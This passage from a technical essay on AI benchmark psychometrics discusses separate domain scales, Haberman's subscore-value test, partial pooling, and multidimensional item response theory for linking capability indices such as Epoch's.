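Some comparisons between fields don't depend on the unit, such as whether the pace doubled in each field or how many months a model is ahead of its field's own trend. For example, Mythos Preview has a seven-month lead on the cyber scale (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Changing the size of a point would change the model's lead in points and the yearly trend by the same factor, so the lead in months would stay the same.

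Time horizons also allow comparisons between fields. AISI tracks them for cyber tasks separately from general capability. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI does not know whether the pace has changed permanently. Doubling times from two fields can be compared, but an hour of expert hacking and an hour of expert accounting do not necessarily require the same increase in ability.

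The main obstacle to fitting separate scales is a lack of links between benchmarks. For example, only five bridge models connect GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and the links they implied differed by almost 12 points. A mathematics-only scale depends directly on such links, whereas the general index can also use indirect ones through coding or science benchmarks.

The same problem arises with exams. The questions shared between versions of an exam may be enough to link the total scores but include only a few from each subject. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, therefore say that the total can typically be equated but its parts cannot. They also discuss using the equated total to link each part across versions. Epoch's domain scales similarly take their links from the general fit.

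A separate scale also assumes that its field involves only one ability, which is not obvious even for mathematics. In Xie and colleagues' analysis, the rank correlation between the general ranking of models and their ranking in a single subject is 0.886 for high school mathematics, 0.847 for abstract algebra and 0.442 for college mathematics. Abstract algebra and college mathematics also differ from the general ranking in nearly opposite ways on one of the main components. These subjects are hard and have few questions, so noise may explain some of the differences. But if they are real, a mathematics scale could have a tilt of its own.

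### When does a domain score add information?

Even if a domain has its own ability, a domain score based on a few noisy results may measure that ability less accurately than the general score does. Testers face this choice when deciding whether to report subscores, which are scores on parts of a test. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005; journal version 2008) proposed a way to decide.

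Let $s$ be the observed subscore and $s_t$ the true one, which is free of measurement noise. Let $x$ and $x_t$ be the observed and true totals. Both $s$ and $x$ can predict $s_t$, and the better predictor is the one with the higher squared correlation. For the subscore, this is its reliability, the share of its variance that is not noise. For the total, it is

$$\rho^2(s_t, x) = \rho^2(s_t, x_t)\,\rho^2(x_t, x)$$

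The last factor is the reliability of the total. The formula splits in two because the noise in the total is unrelated to the true subscore. Haberman's rule is to report a subscore only if

$$\text{reliability of } s > \rho^2(s_t, x_t) \times \text{reliability of } x$$

Suppose the subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has 0.95. If the true scores correlate at 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.95² × 0.95, or 0.86, so the total is the better predictor of the person's true ability in the subject. If they correlate at 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.53, and the subscore is better. The two predict equally well when the correlation is about 0.86. At a correlation of 0.95, the subscore would need about 2.6 times as many questions of the same quality to match the total.

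Many published subscores fail this test. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscore that added information to the total, and the other nine had only some that did. In simulations, a subscore usually needed about 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correcting for noise, to add information.

Broader subscores tend to be more useful than narrower ones. Wedman and Lyrén (2015), in *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores*, report that Haberman found value in the SAT's two section scores but in none of its narrower subtest scores. In their own analysis of a college admission test, every method they used supported the section scores, but the methods disagreed about the subtest scores.

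For a rough prediction before calculating the full test, Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer

$$V = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2$$

where $r_1$ is the subscore's reliability and $r_2$ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for noise. A value above 1 favours reporting the subscore. At a correlation of 0.85, this requires a reliability of about 0.82. Sinharay, Haberman and a colleague later called the equation often inaccurate, but Feinberg and Wainer replied that it works well enough at a sensible level of rounding.

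### Applying the test to AI benchmarks

Epoch AI's median rank correlations, 0.79 within a field and 0.68 between fields, allow a rough version of Haberman's test for domain scales. Suppose there are four fields with the same number of benchmarks in each, and that these medians are ordinary correlations that hold for every pair of benchmarks. Any variation that a benchmark doesn't share with others in its field counts as noise. The table gives the share of the variance in models' true domain ability that each score predicts.

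| Benchmarks per field | Domain score, all models | General average, all models | Domain score, similar dates | General average, similar dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

For the whole pool, the general average predicts better than one domain benchmark and only slightly worse than two. The last two columns remove the progress shared by all fields, assumed to be half of each benchmark's variance. That figure is only an assumption, but removing shared progress shows why domain scores are more useful for models of similar age. Domain scores become noisier, but the general average loses even more of its predictive power.

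Epoch's minimum of two benchmarks therefore seems only just defensible. With so few results, a model can easily look like a specialist by chance. Sinharay and colleagues demonstrate this effect in people by dividing a real exam for prospective teachers into three short tests, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On the first test, 373 people scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science. On each of the other two tests, only about half of them did better in science than in mathematics.

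### Combining the domain score with the general score

Haberman also proposed combining a noisy domain score with the general score in a weighted average. Sinharay and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary candidate who gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and a total close to the average. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from her mathematics score alone, 18.3 from her total alone, and 14.4 from the weighted average. The last estimate is close to the first because the mathematics score on this exam is quite reliable. Across the exam's four subjects, weighted averages explained 79–87% of the variance in true subscores, compared with 67–85% for the subscores alone.

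Xie and colleagues apply a similar idea to answers to individual questions. They fit an ability for each subject but penalise differences from the general ability. Without the penalty, these are separate fits, which are noisy for subjects with few questions. An infinitely strong penalty makes the ranking of models the same in every subject, which causes bias where subjects really differ. Xie and colleagues choose the strength by checking predictions on held-out data. In simulations with 100 models and 18 subjects, their method estimated abilities in each subject much better than separate fits at every level of difference they tried.

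On MMLU, the fully pooled ranking, which forces all subjects onto one scale, put 271 models more than 1,000 places lower than the partly pooled ranking did. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was 13th by average score and 17th in the partly pooled ranking, but 734th in the fully pooled one. The fully pooled fit gave a slope of zero to 30% of the questions, including many that these models had answered well. A single scale is therefore not necessarily a safe default. The partly pooled ranking may also be wrong, since most of its top 20 models come from one series whose unusually high scores users had already questioned.

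Partial pooling also understates the strengths of specialists. If a model is far better at software than at anything else, pooling pulls its software score down towards its general score. The more software results the model has, the less its software score should depend on its general score.

### Choosing a scale

Separate domain scales are most useful when capabilities improve at different rates, because estimates of progress then depend on the choice of bridge models. Fitting a domain separately measures its rate of progress better than Epoch's current method does, provided that unsaturated benchmarks and enough bridge models connect each generation to the next. Without those links, Epoch's scales can still show which models are unusually good or bad in a domain.

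Domain scales are also preferable for comparing specialist models. An index may place a coding specialist and a mathematics specialist at the same level, even though a software company would prefer the coding specialist. If both models took the same suitable coding benchmarks, the company can compare those scores directly, without a linked scale. A domain scale helps when the models took different benchmarks within the field. Epoch's website also lets users select their own benchmarks, but they should choose them before looking at the ranking, since it is easy to find a set that favours a particular model.

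The case for a single scale is stronger when data are sparse. For a new model with one unsaturated software result and ten others, the general score may predict software ability better than a domain score based on that one result. The general score may also predict better when abilities are so closely correlated that the domain score mostly adds noise. Small differences between the two sides of Haberman's rule may be due to chance, and *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test them for significance.

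Finally, some users do want an average. A government agency that follows broad AI progress may care about mathematics, software and cybersecurity together, and one number is easier to track than three. The agency should then state the weight it gives each field. If every model has a reliable score in each field, the agency can combine the scores using those weights, so that a developer can't raise its model's overall score just by reporting more results from the model's best field.

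## Can one model with several abilities link everything at once?

The quality of a domain scale is limited by the quality of the links within its field. A single scale can use every link, but it mixes the fields in proportions that nobody chose. Multidimensional IRT is meant to avoid both problems by fitting all the benchmarks together and estimating several abilities for each AI model. A coding benchmark can then inform the estimates of both knowledge and agentic skill. This works well when every model has a score on every benchmark, but when most scores are missing, as in the public data, the results depend heavily on assumptions that don't come from the scores.

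### Linking with several abilities

With $q$ abilities, the formula for a benchmark score is a longer version of the one for knowledge $k$ and agentic skill $a$:

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_q\theta_q - d$$

The values $\theta_1$ to $\theta_q$ are the AI model's capability profile, and the loadings $w$ and the difficulty $d$ mean the same as before.

In the earlier example, the two generations of models average $(k, a) = (0, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$. The newer generation gains 1 on the quiz and 3 on the computer-use test, which a one-ability fit cannot reconcile. A two-ability fit can represent both gains, as a rise of 1 in knowledge and 3 in agentic skill. The distance between the generations on an equally weighted composite is then 2, however many quizzes or computer-use tests the table contains.

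A model with several abilities still needs separate data to link each ability across older and newer models. If no older model took an agentic test, the observed scores would be the same whether agentic skill had risen by 3 or not at all.

### When one skill cannot replace another

The formula above is called compensatory, because a surplus of one ability offsets a lack of another. The alternative, in which a test-taker needs every skill and the chances of success multiply, is called non-compensatory:

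$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_1[\theta_1 - b_1]) \times \dots \times \sigma(\alpha_q[\theta_q - b_q])$$

Each ability has its own slope $\alpha$ and threshold $b$. Suppose all slopes equal 1 and both formulas give an average AI model, at (0, 0), a 50% chance of success on some task. For a model with $k = 2$ and $a = -2$, the compensatory formula still gives 50%, because the two abilities cancel out. The non-compensatory formula gives 95% × 25%, or about 23%.

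In *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025) simulated a million learners answering 120 questions, 100 of which required two skills at once. To test the effect of using the wrong formula, they then fitted the compensatory one, in which strength in one skill can make up for weakness in the other. For learners in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the fit got the weak skill about right but put the strong one roughly 0.4 standard deviations too low, because only a lower estimate of the strong skill could account for the questions they failed. Estimates for learners below average on both skills were up to 0.2 standard deviations too high.

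The two skills were unrelated in this simulation. When skills correlate, fewer learners are much stronger in one skill than the other, and the average error shrinks. But Tamano and colleagues point out that learners who are still uneven get too low a score on their stronger skill. On an AI scale, the uneven test-takers are the specialized models, which are the main reason to estimate several abilities. Error bars would not reveal the problem either, because correcting for the wrong formula changed the calculated uncertainty of the question parameters by less than 2% on average.

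### Why the data do not fix the axes

We cannot tell from the scores alone what the abilities are. Model P is the better agent and model Q has more knowledge. We can describe both models by their knowledge $k$ and agentic ability $a$, or equally well by their general level $g = (k+a)/2$ and their agentic lean $c = (a-k)/2$.

| | Described by $k$ and $a$ | Described by $g$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
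| Model Q | 2.5 and 1 | 1.75 and −0.75 |
| Loadings of the quiz | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Loadings of the computer-use test | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Both descriptions predict the same scores. For P on the quiz, for example, the right-hand column gives 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, as before. But Q leads on the first ability in one description and P leads in the other. In general, if you multiply every capability profile by an invertible matrix $M$ and every row of loadings by $M^{-1}$, the predictions stay the same. So more data of any kind would not show which axes are right.

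Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory* that analysts usually fix the zero and unit of each ability by giving it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They can still rotate the axes. A test designer can prevent this by specifying in advance which abilities each question measures, in a table called a Q-matrix, and setting all other loadings to zero. For example, requiring the quiz to have a loading of zero on the second ability rules out the description by $g$ and $c$. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses such a table to give each of 41 language models a profile of 35 abilities from three mathematics benchmarks. The axes then keep their meaning from one fit to the next, but how well they represent the intended abilities depends on the table's accuracy. If a question listed under algebra mostly tests careful reading, the algebra score will partly measure reading.

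Without a Q-matrix, analysts usually choose the rotation that leaves as many loadings as possible close to zero. Requiring all loadings to be positive also helps, since it rules out the quiz's loading of −1 on $c$. But if every benchmark draws on both abilities, the axes can still rotate a little without any loading becoming negative.

### Counting the linking constants

The freedom to rotate also makes it harder to join two scales that different teams fitted separately. With one ability, converting scores from one scale to the other takes two constants, one to multiply by and one to add. With $q$ abilities, each ability on the new scale may be a mixture of all $q$ abilities on the old one:

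$$\theta_{\text{new}} = A\,\theta_{\text{old}} + B$$

The matrix $A$ has $q^2$ entries and the list $B$ has $q$, so the link needs $q^2 + q$ constants. That is 2 for one ability, 6 for two and 20 for four.

A bridge model with a known profile on both scales supplies $q$ equations, one for each ability, so linking needs at least $q + 1$ bridge models, or five for four abilities. A bridge benchmark supplies $q + 1$ equations, one for each of its $q$ loadings and one for its difficulty, so four bridge benchmarks could also be enough for four abilities. But these minimums leave no extra data to average out noise, and the bridges have to differ in their mix of abilities. Five models with nearly the same profile would determine little more than one model would. If a Q-matrix assigns every benchmark to a single ability, the abilities cannot mix, and the number of constants to estimate falls to $2q$,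 or eight for four abilities.

Fitting the whole table at once avoids calculating these constants, but the overlap between benchmarks still has to contain the same information. In a simulated mathematics test by Li and colleagues, the two-ability link correctly put the new group's average written-answer ability at 0 when the bridge contained both multiple-choice and written-answer questions. When the bridge was entirely multiple-choice, the link put it at 0.2 standard deviations, whether the two abilities correlated at 0.5 or at 1, because the shared questions provided little information about written-answer ability. The one-ability link with the same bridge had a smaller error at the average, although Li and colleagues prefer several abilities overall when the formats differ.

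### The Epoch index with four abilities

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version of the Epoch index with four abilities. It treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models. Each benchmark has a positive loading on each of the four abilities, a difficulty, its own level of noise and a minimum expected score from guessing, which is 25% for a test with four options.

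Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, and the fit has to estimate four abilities from them. When the lab ran the fit repeatedly without further assumptions, the runs split between two sets of axes.

The lab therefore added two priors, which are assumptions that a Bayesian fit combines with the data. The first is a strict ordering of the groups of people. For example, experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee at least as good as its members. The second is a mild expectation that each release in a family of AI models improves on the one before, by more if more time has passed. The runs still disagreed about the axes when the lab used only the first prior, but all ten found the same four axes when it used both. When the lab tried three abilities with both priors,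 the runs disagreed again.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it best | Best AI models compared with people, in most runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and other science questions, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
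| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people |

To test the fit, the lab predicted each score from all the others and summed the logarithms of the probability densities predicted for the actual scores. On this measure, the four-ability version with priors beat a one-ability fit by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, and beat the four-ability version without priors by 107, with a standard error of 18. Most of the improvement over one ability therefore came from the extra abilities. The ordering of people on its own did not improve predictions, so the gain from the priors seems to come from the assumption about model families.

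A gain of 1,000 is statistically overwhelming, but it probably overstates how much four abilities help in comparisons among AI models. The one-ability fit also had to cover people, including on the puzzles that the lab excludes from its own one-ability index. The lab also counts each reasoning setting of a model separately, so some of the left-out scores may have been easy to predict from the same model at another setting. A comparison using only AI models, with one setting each, would be more informative.

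Even with both priors, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people and 18 AI models differently from the other six. On the agentic axis, nine small models from 2023 and 2024 came out lower in these four runs, and nine models from 2022 and 2023 came out higher. The groups of people were on average 2.7 units lower on that axis, a very large difference given that the lab counts an ability as well estimated if its standard deviation is below 0.33. In the other six runs, the best AI models had just reached the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks and would pass committees of experts by mid-2027, while in these four they were about to pass every group of people.

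Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The lab bases its main forecasts on the solution that more runs reached, but the six-to-four split does not mean that this solution has a 60% chance of being right, because the solution a run reaches depends partly on where it started. The two solutions disagree most on the agentic axis because the lab had only a handful of human results for agentic tasks.

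### An axis made of old tests

The legacy axis reflects which models were tested on which benchmarks. The lab's data has no scores for models released after mid-2024 on the eight benchmarks that define the axis most clearly, and most of the models that were tested on them already scored around 90%. People lead on this axis only compared with those older models.

The fit still has to give each recent model a value on the legacy axis, and that value comes mainly from the assumption about model families. It would be odd if a model that answers graduate-level science questions better than specialists did worse than average adults on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The lab calls the human lead on this axis an artefact of the data and makes no forecasts for the axis.

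The simplest remedy is to run the old tests on current models, as the lab suggests. This should take little compute, because most of the questions are short. It might also show that there is no separate legacy ability. Tests run on only one generation of models can appear to measure a distinct ability because no newer model's scores link them to the rest of the table.

The assumption about model families affects the other axes too. If a new model has few agentic results, its agentic score tends to rise above its predecessor's because the prior favors an increase. If a developer improved its models' mathematics in a way that weakened their agentic skill, the scores would show the decline only with a good number of agentic results.

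### What a complete table makes possible

Multidimensional IRT needs far fewer assumptions when no scores are missing. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (April 2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues gave 65 language models the same 109,564 questions. The questions came from 27 benchmarks, which they divided into 163 tasks. One component explained almost 70% of the variance, and a comparison with random data supported keeping up to three components.

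They gave each model a general ability, which affects every question, and two extra abilities with loadings that vary by question. This is similar to the bifactor structure that Hardy and colleagues preferred, except that the extra abilities can span several benchmarks. The fitting procedure also rewards predicting answers well from the general ability alone, which keeps the estimates stable when a model has answered only a few questions.

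To test the method, Krumdick and colleagues fitted the questions' parameters using 55 of the models and treated the other ten as new. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models. For each new model, a procedure picked questions one at a time from 16 tasks, based on the model's earlier answers, and then predicted its average score on 112 other tasks. The predictions were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 after 128.

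The extra abilities helped mainly when there was enough data to estimate them. With 16 questions, a one-ability fit predicted about as well, but with 128, the fit with several abilities had a smaller error on every task. The extra abilities also made almost no difference when the questions and predictions came from the same task, where the average error after 16 questions was 5.5 points with several abilities and 5.4 with one. They helped when predicting one kind of task from another, which a linked scale also requires.

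The 112 tasks were new only to the ten models being tested. The other 55 models had answered all the tasks' questions, so the loadings and difficulties were already known. The study therefore tests how well one can place a new model on established benchmarks, but not how well one can place a new benchmark that few models have taken. The main results also exclude reasoning models, though a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 that included BoolQ questions found no clear loss of accuracy. Most of the tasks are short and have definite answers, so this study, too, largely omits agentic skill.

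Still, the method may make it possible to fill gaps in a table with little computation. By favouring questions that need little text, Krumdick and colleagues reached an average error of 7 points with about 22,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per model, compared with 141,000 when they ignored how much text each question needed. Testers could do this for hundreds of older models, as long as they are still available.

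### Reporting one number with stated weights

A capability profile does not rank models, but many users still want a ranking. Projection provides one by combining the abilities into a single number. In the simplest version, the analyst estimates each model's $k$ and $a$ and then reports a composite with published weights. With equal weights, P gets 2.00 and Q gets 1.75, and adding ten quizzes to the table would leave both scores unchanged apart from noise. A one-ability fit also projects the abilities onto a composite, called the reference composite, but the benchmarks in the table determine its weights.

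Another version builds a new one-ability scale for a chosen target. Sabel, Holling and Doebler (2026), in *Projection of multidimensional count data IRT models and their empirical indistinguishability*, extend this version to tests whose results are counts, such as the number of ideas a person comes up with. The analyst first rotates the axes so that the target is ability 1, and then averages over the other abilities. Each test gets a new slope on the target:

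$$\text{new slope} = w_1 + \rho_2 w_2 + \dots + \rho_q w_q$$

Here $\rho_j$ is how much ability $j$ rises on average when the target rises by one unit. If the target is knowledge, and knowledge and agentic skill have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, a pure test of agentic skill gets a slope of 0.8. The test gives some information about knowledge because models with more agentic skill tend to have more knowledge.

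The new slopes alone do not remove the tilt. With equal weights as the target, the quiz and the computer-use test both get a slope of 1. Suppose P and Q each take three quizzes and one computer-use test, all equally informative. Standard scoring treats the four results as independent given the target, so P gets about (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5 and Q gets about 2.1. These scores are almost the same as in the ordinary one-ability fit, and they wrongly put Q ahead. The three quizzes are not independent given the target, because a model whose knowledge is higher than its composite will do better on all of them. To get the intended scores of 2.00 and 1.75, we have to estimate $k$ and $a$ first and then apply the weights.

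Sabel and colleagues describe this dependence as an open problem. In their data from 1,318 adolescents, scores on five creativity tests still correlated at 0.30 to 0.37 after projection onto processing speed. In their simulation, which used three or four abilities that correlated at 0.3, the rank correlation between true and estimated values of the target reached 0.93 with the projected version but never exceeded 0.49 with an ordinary one-ability fit. The projected version also had smaller errors, with a root mean square error of at most 0.99, compared with more than 1.03. But it did not reduce the bias, since both methods underestimated the target on average, and it brought no overall improvement on the full model with several abilities. The advantage over one ability would probably be smaller for AI, where abilities seem to correlate more strongly. The advantage is also partly built in,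 because a blend of several abilities is bound to be a poor measure of one chosen target.

The choice of rotation can also bring back hidden weights. In the simulation, rotating towards the direction that explains the most variance gave the highest rank correlations. This may produce precise scores, but the selection of tests then determines the target again.

The ROAR reading tests show that projection is not always the best choice in practice. For its composite of letter, word and phoneme tests, ROAR chose a one-ability fit over both candidates that were projected from several abilities. The chosen fit is based on 930 questions and 34,472 participants, and it also gives a score to pupils who skipped one of the three tests.

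### What stated weights cannot repair

Publishing a composite's weights does not fill in missing scores. Suppose P was tested only on quizzes, which put its knowledge at 1. If the two abilities correlate at 0.8, the best estimate of its agentic skill is 0.8, and the equally weighted composite is 0.9 instead of the true 2.00. An ordinary one-ability scale gives about 1.0 from the same quizzes, so adding the second ability has not improved the estimate. It does widen the error bars, and even if the quizzes are free of noise, the composite's 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.4. That interval would contain the true value for most models, but not for one as unusual as P.

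The weights also mean little if the axes depend on the priors. An index that weighted the Policy Lab's four axes equally would base a quarter of every new model's score on the legacy axis, where the value comes mostly from an assumption. Fitting three abilities instead of four would also change the axes being weighted.

We can avoid the second problem by attaching the weights to named benchmarks instead of abilities. For example, the composite could be a model's predicted logit averaged over a quiz and a computer-use test. For P, this is (1 + 3)/2 = 2.00 whether we describe the model by $k$ and $a$ or by $g$ and $c$, because rotating the axes never changes a prediction. Users may also find it easier to choose between named tests than between statistical axes. But if none of a model's results give information about agentic skill, its predicted score on the computer-use test will still come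 from the prior.
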